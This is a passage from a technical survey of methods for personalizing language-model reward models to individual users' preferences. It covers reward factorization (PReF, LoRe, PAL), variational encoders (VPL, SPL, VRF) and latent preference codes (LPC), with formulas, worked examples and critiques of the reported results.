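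*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF at about the same time. PReF uses the same weighted sum but allows negative weights. Because the result of training depends on the starting point, PReF first fills the table of users and pairs with the recorded choices, in place of the unknown log-odds. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then breaks this table into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one number per user and one number per pair. The patterns that account for the largest share of the table provide the starting values for the weights and factors. Training then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out either the SVD or the penalty, results varied more between training runs.

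The same decomposition can help developers choose the number of factors. If K factors generated the choices, roughly K patterns should stand out, and the rest should be small and of similar size because they reflect noise. A plot of the sizes has an elbow where the decline levels off. In one of the PReF datasets, the elbow came at about six. With 40 choices from each new user, the reward model's accuracy also improved little beyond six factors. Developers could therefore choose the number from the plot without training a model for every candidate, although this agreement comes from a single dataset.

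The SVD needs many users to have judged the same pairs, and most preference datasets do not have this overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore mainly used language models to simulate users.

### Choosing the next question

PReF also chooses which pair to show a new user next. It picks the pair for which the current evidence leaves the reward gap most uncertain. The evidence so far is summed up in a matrix:

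H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the questions already asked, p is the predicted probability of the user's choice, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty. Each question adds information along the direction of its own d, and adds the most when the answer was hard to predict. The uncertainty about a new pair with difference d is proportional to √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d).

In the example, all three questions set brevity against warmth, so the answers give some information about the balance between the two but less about how strongly the user cares about both. With β = 1 and differences of length one, the uncertainty is 0.53 for a pair that trades the factors off equally and 0.90 for a pair in which one response is both briefer and warmer. PReF would therefore select the second kind of pair. That question would be useless under LoRe, which requires the weights to sum to one,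 because a response that is one point better on both factors always scores exactly one point higher.

If no suitable pair of responses exists, PReF has a language model write one, steering the two towards opposite ends of the uncertain direction. In the experiments, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 chosen at random.

### How well PReF worked

Shenfeld and colleagues built one dataset, Attributes, from seven opposed pairs of traits, such as wanting long or short answers. Each of 84 simulated users had two traits, and a language model made 100 choices for each user. The second dataset started from PRISM, which contains the preferences of about 1,500 people from many countries. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so they did not compare the same pairs of responses. The researchers added simulated choices until each prompt had 50.

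With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF beat a single shared reward by 10% to 15% on AUC, a measure of how well a model separates preferred from rejected responses. A reward model trained on one user alone needed about 25 times as many answers to match it. PReF also outperformed written instructions on PRISM, where a language model compared each method's responses with the unpersonalised model's. PReF's responses won 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten, while responses that followed instructions written by the participants won 61.9% of the time.

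These tests favour the method, because simulated users with two fixed traits nearly satisfy the linear model by design. Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 28 volunteers, using the factors learned from Attributes. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights, and in the last 15 the volunteer chose between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's default one. Volunteers chose the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

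The volunteers preferred the adjusted answers, but not necessarily because the adjustments were personal. No volunteer saw answers tuned to another volunteer's weights or to the group's average weights. If most of the 28 volunteers shared a taste that GPT-4o's default answers did not meet, such as a preference for shorter answers, the same adjustment for everyone might have been preferred just as often.

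The learned weights can steer a language model without retraining it for each person. The simplest way is to generate several responses and keep the one with the highest personal reward. Bose and colleagues also derive a version without a reward model, which trains K policies and uses DPO's log-ratio β log [π_k(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as the k-th basis function. When the weights sum to one, the reference policy cancels out of the solution, and the best policy for a user is a weighted geometric mean of the K policies. Their experiments test only reward models.

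### Ideal points and prototypes

A weighted sum seems to imply that more of a factor is always better, or always worse. But people may want an answer of medium length. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start instead from the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Every person has a favourite point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response lies closer to it. The reward is minus the squared distance from the response f(x, y) to the user's point v_u, which expands to

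2 v_u · f(x, y) − ‖f(x, y)‖² − ‖v_u‖²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. The remaining terms form the linear factor model, with personal weights 2v_u and one additional factor, ‖f(x, y)‖², whose weight is −1 for everyone. If length ℓ is the only feature and someone's ideal is ℓ₀, the factors are ℓ and ℓ² and the weights are 2ℓ₀ and −1. A linear model can therefore express a preference for intermediate values if φ includes a suitable nonlinear function of the features.

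PAL learns K prototypes and restricts each user's ideal point to a mixture of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In a second version, the prototypes depend on the prompt and an inner product replaces the distance. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula. Adding a new user again requires learning only their mixture weights.

On simulated users with several true prototypes, learning more than one prototype raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Additional prototypes made predictions worse when there were too few choices per user. They made little difference on real choices between summaries of Reddit posts, where preference accuracy for annotators in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

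Chen and colleagues suggest that data collection removes the differences between annotators that PAL is meant to model. Annotators often work from strict written criteria, and some projects select or monitor them by how often they agree with the researchers. In one dataset of choices between generated images, users agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one of them had judged.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with PAL and with variational preference learning (VPL), which summarises a user's choices with an encoder network. They tested the methods on the simulated Attributes users. The paper reports the scores as AUC in its text but as win rates in the table's caption.

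| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

PReF outperforms VPL only after ten answers, when fitting explicit weights makes better use of the extra data. The users in this test differ along a few opposed traits, which suits signed weights particularly well.

### Whether the basis needs user labels

A simpler approach would be to train an ordinary reward model on anonymous pairs and personalise only its last layer. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) compared this with a reward-feature model, which has the same linear form as LoRe and PReF. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and created simulated users who each liked or disliked each property. These users ranked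 the responses in UltraFeedback. The researchers did not give the reward-feature model the 13 properties, so it had to learn 32 features from the users' choices.

After ten choices from a new user, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Personalising the last layer of a reward model trained on pooled choices worked no better than using a single reward for everyone, probably because pooled training does little to preserve information about a property that half the users like and half dislike. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both language models from 2024, were given the same ten choices in their prompts and performed no better than chance. They may predict real tastes better than the artificial ones tested here, such as a dislike of adverbs.

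Barreto and colleagues also work out how to divide a budget of comparisons among annotators. Their bound on the difference between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population depends on

(within-person variance / n + between-person variance) / m

where m is the number of annotators and n the number of choices from each. More choices per person reduce only the first term. However large n becomes, an error remains that only more people can reduce. For a fixed total, the bound is smallest with one choice per person. But one choice is not enough to estimate that person's weights, so developers need as many annotators as possible with enough choices from each to fit the model. Tests with more annotators agreed with the theory: predictions for new users improved.

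In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to find a basis without user labels. They subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's for about 550,000 pairs, then use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a reward function. A few choices from a new user then determine the weights, which are larger for functions that better predict those choices.

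These directions describe how the paired responses differ, and they contain much less information about preferences than the procedure suggests. If the annotator had picked the other response, the difference d would become −d, but the product d dᵀ that the analysis averages would stay the same. The annotator's choices affect the result only through the mean difference, which the analysis subtracts. Luo and colleagues justify the method with an approximation in which preference learning also leads to a principal component. However, the constant they leave unspecified is −1/4, and with a negative constant their equation's only solution is a zero weight vector.

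The method can still be useful, since people may care about some of the main ways in which responses differ. Luo and colleagues tested it on five categories of preference, including humour and scientific rigour, with five example choices for each. Using embeddings from a small reward model, the method reached 90% accuracy, compared with 71% for a single reward. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 85%, so most of the improvement came from having many directions and a few labelled examples to choose between them. Luo and colleagues did not inspect individual components to find out what each measures.

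### Opposite tastes

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative, which limits the preferences it can represent. For example, if its only basis function measures formality, every user's reward increases with formality, and LoRe cannot represent a user who prefers casual answers. Signed weights would allow that user to have a negative weight.

Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users who often wanted opposite things. With one basis function, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, about the same as guessing, while their method, which allows weights of either sign, predicted 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two basis functions, because one can measure formality and the other can measure its negative.

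The restriction requires at most one extra function, however many factors there are. With two signed factors, each user is a point on a plane, and a large enough triangle contains all the points. Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of its corners, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so three basis functions placed at the corners reproduce every user's reward function exactly. By the same argument, K + 1 functions are enough for K signed factors.

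With non-negative weights, a new user whose tastes are more extreme than the basis allows will get the closest available mixture of the shared reward functions. This may be a sensible safeguard when the weights are estimated from three choices, but it will underestimate how unusual some users are.

### Why a single factor has no fixed meaning

Signed weights create a different problem. Take any invertible K × K matrix R, replace the factors φ with Rφ, and replace each user's weights w with (R⁻¹)ᵀw. Every reward stays the same:

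((R⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Rφ) = w · φ

Two developers can train on the same data and obtain different factors that no one's choices can distinguish. In the example, the first developer's model gave the user weights of 0.54 on brevity and 0.27 on warmth. A second developer might obtain the factors "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth", with weights of 0.405 and 0.135. In the first choice, the winner led by 2 in brevity and trailed by 1 in warmth, so the first model gives a gap of 0.54 × 2 − 0.27 × 1 = 0.81. The winner's leads on the second model's factors are 1 and 3, so the gap is again 0.405 × 1 + 0.135 × 3 = 0.81. The first developer could report that people differ in how much they value warmth, while the second has no separate factor for warmth.

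Penalizing the squared length of the weights does not determine a unique set of shared reward functions, because rotating the axes leaves all lengths unchanged. Requiring non-negative weights rules out some sets but still leaves more than one. For example, with three shared reward functions, users can be drawn as points inside a triangle whose corners are those functions. Any larger triangle around it also contains all the users, but its corners are different reward functions.

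The ambiguity also affects comparisons between people. Two users with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have nearly identical rewards if the two factors are nearly identical functions. Grouping users by their raw weights can therefore produce different groups in different training runs.

Several things do not depend on R and are safe to interpret:

- The complete reward function of any user, w_u · φ(x, y), and the difference between two users' rewards.
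- The average reward across users, which Eldagla and colleagues separate from each person's deviation.
- The set of all reward functions that some choice of weights can produce.

Developers who want separate axes must add a rule for choosing them. Eldagla and colleagues suggest applying an SVD to the users' deviations from the average, followed by varimax, a rotation that makes each axis depend strongly on a few quantities and weakly on the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues took the principal components of PReF's factors on the Attributes data and had GPT-4 label each component from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the traits used to generate the data. Such axes are reproducible, but they depend on the rule and the sample of users.

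Barreto and colleagues note that developers can also fix some factors in advance by adding hand-made features for agreed measures such as safety or factuality. The weight on a hand-made feature has a clear meaning only if the learned factors cannot reproduce that feature. Otherwise, training can shift weight from the hand-made feature to the learned factors without changing any predictions.

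## Encoders that infer a person's preferences

An encoder is a neural network that estimates z from a person's past choices, which avoids solving a small optimisation problem to fit weights to each new person. During training, the network learns from many people how choices relate to tastes, for instance that someone who twice picked the shorter answer will probably want a short answer again. It can output a distribution over z to show how uncertain the estimate is.

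### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced the encoder on which most later work builds. Variational preference learning (VPL) turns a set C of one person's past choices into a personal reward in four steps:

1. A pretrained language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding.
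2. For each past choice, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses into one vector. An attention layer, which learns how much weight each choice deserves, merges these vectors.
3. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every dimension of z, which has 512 or 1,024 dimensions in the language experiments. Together they define a Gaussian, the approximate posterior q(z | C).
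4. A second network, the decoder, takes a value of z drawn from this Gaussian and the embedding of a new response, and outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together. Each step takes a set C and another choice by the same person, and maximises

E_{z∼q(z | C)}[log σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z))] − β KL(q(z | C) ∥ p(z))

Here β is the weight of the KL term and is unrelated to the β in DPO. With β = 1, this is the evidence lower bound. The prior p(z) is the same for everyone, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. The KL term then adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) per dimension, which is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. For a user with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 in one dimension, that dimension adds 0.82.

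On larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues had to show the model each choice four or eight times, with a different set C each time, before the encoder learned well. They also used the Gaussian to choose questions whose answers should reveal the most about a new user's z. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

### Putting personal rewards on one scale

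A policy for many users learns from rewards computed with many values of z, and Poddar and colleagues found that the size of these rewards varied greatly from one z to another. Users' choices do little to limit this variation. If a user's choices are perfectly consistent, larger gaps in reward always fit them better, as in the example with three choices above, so the scale of the rewards depends on how training happens to go. Users with large rewards then dominate the training of the policy.

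The remedy is to replace the raw reward with a probability:

r̃(x, y, z) = E_{y′}[σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z))]

The average runs over a set of comparison responses y′, so r̃ is the chance that this user would prefer y to a typical alternative. This is the Borda count for one person's inferred tastes instead of a whole population's, and it likewise discards strength of preference. A response that leads every alternative by 4 scores 0.98, and one that leads by 8 scores 1.00.

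Poddar and colleagues applied this fix to simulated robots, using 1,000 comparison states from the dataset. In a maze where users wanted the robot to reach different goals, the robot succeeded more often with the fix than with raw rewards or two simpler ways of normalising them. In their language experiments, they trained reward models but no policies.

### The original results

The simplest language test, Pets, consists of sentences about animals. Two simulated types of user both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats. The other tests use UltraFeedback, and each simulated user picks the response GPT-4 scored higher on a single criterion. The two-type version uses helpfulness and honesty, and the four-type version adds instruction-following and truthfulness. The table gives preference accuracy for models built on GPT-2, a small language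 model from 2019.

| Test | Single reward | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Pets, cats against dogs only | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The 25-point gain with two types depends heavily on the choice of data. Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two types disagree, about 4,000 of the roughly 64,000 in UltraFeedback. Any model without information about the user's type must score about 50% on these pairs. When they trained on a single type of user, VPL scored 77.2% and an ordinary reward model 77.0%, so the encoder didn't lower the score when there was nothing to personalise.

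The past choices also came from a fixed list of 100 pairs, or 16 in a test with a larger model. An encoder could memorize which choices on those pairs go with which type of user, without learning anything about honesty or helpfulness in general. That would be enough for a service that gives every new user the same questionnaire, but not for one that has to learn from whatever users happen to choose in conversation, which Poddar and colleagues leave for future work.

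The UltraFeedback tests set β to zero, which removes the KL term. Without that term, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the width of the Gaussian need not reflect how uncertain the model should be about a user. The UltraFeedback results therefore support encoders in general but provide little evidence about the variational part of the method.

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use an encoder that computes a single value of z instead of a distribution. It turns each past choice into a vector and computes z from the average of the vectors, so it accepts any number of choices, including none. They tested it on artificial options that are numbers between 0 and 1. Two equally common types of user agree about options below 0.5, but above 0.5, one type prefers larger numbers and the other smaller ones.

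If the options are spread evenly, the types disagree on half of all pairs. Someone who knew both types' tastes but not which type a user belonged to would then predict 75% of choices correctly. Each past choice has a 50% chance of revealing the type, after which every prediction would be correct. This gives a ceiling to compare with the encoder's accuracy:

| Past choices | Encoder | Best possible |
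|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 3 | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% |
| 10 | 97% | 100% |

The encoder learns to recognise the types, but it needs about three choices to infer as much as an ideal observer does from one. Inference is much harder with real text. For their UltraFeedback test, Kobalczyk and colleagues again kept only pairs on which helpfulness and honesty conflict.

### Posterior collapse

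Restricting the data to disagreements forces the decoder to use z, because the text of the responses alone doesn't predict the choice. In ordinary preference data, people agree about many pairs, so a decoder can predict many choices without information about who is choosing. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that on such data VPL often undergoes posterior collapse and becomes an ordinary single-reward model.

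They attribute the collapse to two conditions that reinforce each other. Compressing several long texts and noisy choices into z is difficult, so z is an unreliable signal early in training. The decoder also receives the full prompt and response, from which it can predict choices better than chance without z. It learns to rely on the text, and the encoder then gets little feedback on how to improve z. In the failed runs, the means and log-variances initially held some information about users but drifted towards zero, where the Gaussian equals the prior. Replacing z with a random draw from the prior barely changed the decoder's predictions.

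The KL penalty in these runs was too small to explain the posterior collapse, although a heavy penalty is the textbook cause. Kim and Kim used values of β between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. At the middle value, a KL divergence of 0.82 in each of 1,024 dimensions would add only 0.0025 to the loss, compared with 0.69 for guessing a single choice. With two types of user, collapse was complete at the smallest β and absent at the middle one. A penalty this small can hardly be why the decoder stopped using the information, though it can remove information that the decoder is not using.

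Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, report a related failure in robot simulations. In two environments, the encoder's mean became NaN, the value computers return for an undefined calculation. They call this posterior collapse, although this numerical error halts training, whereas a collapsed encoder runs normally but outputs nothing useful. Giving the encoder fewer past choices often made training more stable.

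Even when training finished, VPL could fail to tell users apart. In a kitchen with two simulated users, one interested in the microwave and the other in the kettle, it averaged 50.4% accuracy over five runs, compared with 50.0% for a single reward for both users. Accuracy for each user varied by about 39 points between runs while the average stayed almost constant, so individual runs mostly satisfied one user at the other's expense. Kalra and colleagues' own method, which was also given the identity of the user who made each choice, reached 100%. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues found in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) that VPL predicted real people's choices less well than an ordinary fine-tuned reward model.

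### The swap test

Kim and Kim check for collapse by inventing a user with exactly opposite tastes. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in every pair from a real set of choices, then run the encoder again. If the encoder has learned anything about preferences, its output should change.

They compared two runs on the Pets data. In the run with a language model of 3 billion parameters, the encoder worked, and the swap changed the mean from μ to approximately −μ. The variance stayed the same, which makes sense because the swapped choices contain as much evidence as the originals. In the run with 8 billion parameters, the swap changed neither the mean nor the variance. VPL's accuracy on Pets was 99.7% with the smaller model and 75.3% with the larger one, so using a stronger language model doesn't prevent the encoder from failing.

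If an encoder gives users with opposite preferences the same mean, that is clear evidence of a problem. Means with opposite signs are less essential, since the decoder could learn to distinguish the users from any two distinct points. They are a natural arrangement, though, because the prior is centred on zero.

### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim turn this observation into a training method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), which changes VPL in three ways. One change is an additional loss that rewards the mirrored pattern. Let μ and ℓ be the encoder's mean and log-variance for a user, and μ′ and ℓ′ the same quantities after the swap:

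L_guide = ½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, so the loss is zero when the swap reverses the mean and leaves the direction of the log-variance unchanged. The constant η, set to 0.1, gives the mean more weight than the log-variance. Because the cosine does not depend on length, means of 0.001 and −0.001 give almost as low a loss as means of 1 and −1. The loss alone therefore does not force the encoder to separate users by a useful distance.

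Another change gives z a more flexible distribution. A Gaussian has one peak, which is a poor description of someone who probably belongs to one of two quite different groups. SPL passes each draw from the Gaussian through two steps of a normalising flow, a sequence of reversible transformations that can bend a simple distribution into a complicated one:

z_new = shift(z, c_d) + scale(z, c_s) ⊙ z

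The symbol ⊙ means multiplication dimension by dimension. The encoder also outputs a vector c, which becomes c′ after the swap. Half their difference, c_d = ½(c − c′), changes sign under the swap and so describes the direction of the user's preferences. Half their sum, c_s = ½(c + c′), does not change and describes the background, such as what the questions were about. An ordinary flow would feed c into both functions. Kim and Kim prove that separating the two parts gives a tighter upper limit on how far the final z can depart from the mirrored pattern, though this does not guarantee a smaller departure in every case.

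Finally, SPL changes how the decoder receives z. VPL appends z to the response's embedding, where the decoder can easily ignore it. In SPL, a network computes a scale and a shift from z and applies them to every number in the embedding. This lets the model adjust how strongly a user's inferred preferences affect the reward.

### Two and four types of simulated user

Kim and Kim compared the methods on users simulated from UltraFeedback. Each user is a set of up to eight choices, which Kim and Kim calculated from GPT-4's scores on one criterion. The ranges below cover two language models and, for VPL and SPL, three values of β. A dimension of z counts as active if its mean varies noticeably from user to user.

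| | Single reward | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types: accuracy | 62.3–62.6% | 62.0–62.7% | 62.6–63.7% |
| Two types: active dimensions | – | 0–91% | 70–97% |
| Four types: accuracy | 57.1–57.4% | 56.9–57.3% | 61.5–62.5% |
| Four types: active dimensions | – | 0% | 77–96% |

With four types, VPL had no active dimensions at any setting and predicted no better than a single reward. SPL avoided this collapse and gained about five percentage points. With two types the gain was only about one point, compared with the 25 points that Poddar and colleagues reported for VPL over a single reward. The two studies' data must differ, because a single reward could not score 62% if two equally common types always gave opposite answers to the same pairs.

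Active dimensions are a poor guide to whether a model personalises well. In one setting with two types, 91% of VPL's dimensions were active, but its accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for a single reward. The encoder was responding to differences between users' choices, but those differences did not help the decoder. Developers also need to check accuracy, ideally by comparing predictions made with a user's own z to those made with someone else's.

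Removing parts of SPL shows that the flow matters most. The figures below are for four types and the larger of the two language models.

| Parts added to VPL | Accuracy | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Swap loss | 57.2% | 0% |
| Scale-and-shift decoder | 57.0% | 0% |
| Swap loss and scale-and-shift decoder | 56.9% | 0% |
| Flow | 59.1% | 11% |
| Flow and swap loss | 62.1% | 94% |
| Flow and scale-and-shift decoder | 62.1% | 93% |
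| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

The swap loss, after which the method is named, had no effect on accuracy here on its own and added 0.1 points once the other two parts were in place. It helped more with the smaller model, where removing it reduced accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices to imitate careless users, the full method still scored 61.4%, but removing the scale-and-shift decoder reduced accuracy to 58.1%.

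SPL also needs a reasonable number of choices from each user. With two to four instead of up to eight, its accuracy fell to 58.1%, about one point above a single reward. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to help with new users. Training SPL takes less than 2% more computing time than training VPL.

### Variational reward factorization

SPL keeps a decoder that could in principle ignore z. Lee and colleagues instead use the encoder's output to set a person's weights in the linear factor model. Their method, variational reward factorization (VRF), represents each user and K shared reference points as Gaussians in the same space. Each reference point belongs to one reward function in the basis, and the closer a user is to it, the more weight that function gets.

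The encoder first turns each past choice i into its own Gaussian, with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². It then combines them by precision, which is one divided by the variance:

μ_u = Σ(μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ(1 / σ_i²), σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1 / σ_i²)

Suppose three choices suggest positions of 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0 on some dimension, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. The third choice is ambiguous and has a precision of only 0.25, compared with 2 for each of the others. Weighting the positions by precision gives a combined mean of 0.79, whereas a plain average would be 0.27. The combined variance is 0.24.

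This formula captures uncertainty from scarce data but not from contradictory data. Two choices with a variance of 0.5 each give a combined variance of 0.25, whether their means are both 1 or are 1 and −1. Lee and colleagues want users with varied tastes to have wider distributions, and they show an example of one who does. But the encoder never compares one choice with another, so the extra width can come only from the variance it assigns to each choice.

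To turn the user's position into weights, VRF measures the squared Wasserstein distance to each reference point k. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another, and for these Gaussians it has a simple form:

W_k² = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²) / D

D is the number of dimensions, 64 in the experiments. The weights are proportional to exp(−W_k² / τ), where τ controls how strongly the nearest point dominates. With two reference points at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Because many users' choices have shaped the reference points, even someone with a single recorded choice gets a plausible combination of known tastes. The user's uncertainty affects the weights only if the reference points differ in width, because otherwise the σ term adds the same amount to every distance and cancels.

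### Discounting uncertain rewards

VRF also changes the Bradley–Terry loss. Let Δ_k be the winner's lead over the loser according to reward function k. The user's weights w_k give an average lead m and a variance v, which measures how much the reward functions disagree about this pair:

m = Σ w_k Δ_k, v = Σ w_k (Δ_k − m)²

The loss is −log σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)). The denominator comes from a standard approximation for averaging a logistic function over a Gaussian, and it moves the predicted probability towards 50% when v is large. For a user with equal weights on two reward functions, the predicted probability is 88% if both give the winner a lead of 2. If one gives a lead of 4 and the other 0, the average lead is still 2, but the prediction falls to 78%.

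The discounted loss treats weights of one half as uncertainty about which reward function applies. Under the linear model, a user who cares equally about both would choose the winner 88% of the time, but the loss does not distinguish this case from uncertainty. The discount does not change the predicted winner, because dividing m by a positive number keeps its sign. Any gain in accuracy must come from training, where the discount reduces the influence of ambiguous pairs.

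The last two terms of the training objective are a penalty that pushes reference points apart if they come too close and a KL term that keeps users near the reference points. The KL term's prior is an equal mixture of the K Gaussians, whereas VPL uses a single Gaussian centred on zero.

### Ablations and calibration

Lee and colleagues report that VRF was more accurate than earlier methods on three datasets, and they also tested what each part of it contributes. One dataset, PersonalLLM, has simulated users, each defined by a random weighting of ten existing reward models. The other two contain real people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and between chatbot answers (PRISM).

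| Version | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 92.6% | 61.1% | 58.2% |
| No penalty for close reference points | 91.7% | 61.2% | 58.2% |
| No KL term | 93.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Single Gaussian as prior | 91.7% | 61.1% | 60.2% |
| Plain average of past choices | 94.9% | 62.2% | 61.1% |

The discounted loss and the separation of reference points matter most on PRISM, where each adds 3.6 points. Combining choices by precision adds at most 0.7 points, which on TL;DR is less than the variation between runs. On PersonalLLM, using VPL's usual prior was worse than having no KL term. Pulling every user towards one central point seems to remove some of the differences between users that the method is meant to learn.

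Lee and colleagues also measured calibration, which is separate from accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives a response a 70% chance of winning, the response wins about 70% of the time. They sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the difference between predicted and actual success. VRF had a lower error than an ordinary reward model on PRISM (2.7 percentage points versus 8.4), on PersonalLLM (1.0 versus 1.6), and on TL;DR with 100 training choices per annotator (7.6 versus 13.5). With 150 choices on TL;DR, VRF's error was slightly higher (12.2 versus 11.6), but VRF did better in all four settings on two other measures of the quality of the probabilities.

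The comparison does not show how much of this improvement comes from modelling individual users. The ordinary reward model was overconfident, and the discount in VRF can only make predictions less confident. Dividing all the ordinary model's reward gaps by a suitable constant might give some of the same benefit without using any information about the user.

### The cost of adding a user

For a new user, VRF computes the weights in one forward pass through a small network, which took 0.6 milliseconds in Lee and colleagues' tests on PRISM. VPL's encoder took 0.2 milliseconds. PAL, LoRe and PReF, which fit each new user by repeated gradient steps, took between 83 and 114 milliseconds. At these rates, a million users would take 10 minutes with VRF and more than 30 hours with the slowest method.

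These figures exclude the time the language model needs to read the user's past choices, which Lee and colleagues measured separately. A tenth of a second is also negligible for one person who has just answered ten questions. The saving matters more for a service that has millions of users and updates a user's profile after each new choice.

An encoder is fast but can be inaccurate for someone whose tastes are unlike those in the training data. It applies what it learned from other people without testing whether its estimate explains the new user's choices, while gradient fitting adjusts the user's weights until they fit those choices. This may be why PReF overtook VPL once users had given ten answers. A developer could start from the encoder's estimate and refine it with a few gradient steps once enough choices are available.

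## Discrete codes predicted from the prompt

Latent Preference Coding (LPC), which Gong and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, infers z from the prompt and needs no record of who made each choice. It tries to learn from preference pairs alone, for instance, that safety matters more for "how can I kill someone" than for "how can I kill a Python process". Gong and colleagues leave differences between people to future work.

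### The codebook and the two networks

LPC adds a codebook and two small networks to an ordinary language model. The codebook is a list of K learned vectors, or codes, e_1, …, e_K. Each is as long as the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes at every token (4,096 in Llama 3 8B, one of the models tested). Gong and colleagues intend each code to represent one factor behind people's choices, but they don't specify which one. They tried codebooks of 8 to 256 codes.

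The posterior network works only during training, when the outcome of the comparison is available:

q(z | x, y_w ≻ y_l) = softmax(MLP_posterior([h_w ; h_l]))

Here h_w is the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the winning response, after the model has processed the prompt and that response, and h_l is the same for the losing response. The network concatenates the two, always with the winner first, so the order shows which response won. The two-layer MLP outputs one score per code, and the softmax turns the scores into K probabilities.

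The prior network has only the prompt to go on. Its input h_x is the hidden state at the prompt's last token:

p(z | x) = softmax(MLP_prior(h_x))

Suppose the winning answer to "how can I kill someone" is a refusal and the losing answer gives instructions. The posterior network takes both answers as input, so it can put most of its probability on a code that favours refusals. The KL term in the training loss then trains the prior network to predict that code from the question. When given a similar question, the prior network can select the code before any answer exists. Because both distributions cover the same finite list of codes, the KL divergence between them is a sum of K terms, one for each code.

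### Gumbel-softmax

Drawing a code at random causes a problem for training. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn code the same and occasionally switches it to another, so there is no useful gradient.

The solution starts from a way of drawing a code that keeps the randomness separate from the probabilities. For each code k with probability π_k, the method draws a number u_k uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the Gumbel noise G_k = −log(−log u_k), and adds it to log π_k. It then picks the code with the largest sum, which is code k with probability exactly π_k. This works because −log(u_k)/π_k has the distribution of a waiting time for an event that happens at rate π_k. The code with the largest sum has the shortest wait, and an event's chance of coming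 first is proportional to its rate.

Picking the largest sum is still a jump. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced it with a softmax, which gives every code a weight:

c_k = exp((log π_k + G_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + G_j)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to selecting a single code. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) independently found the same formula in *The Concrete Distribution*. The table shows the calculation for one draw with three codes.

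| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability π | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Random number u | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Noise G | −0.19 | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| log π + G | −0.70 | −0.17 | −1.94 |
| Weight c at τ = 5 | 0.346 | 0.384 | 0.270 |
| Weight c at τ = 1 | 0.336 | 0.567 | 0.097 |
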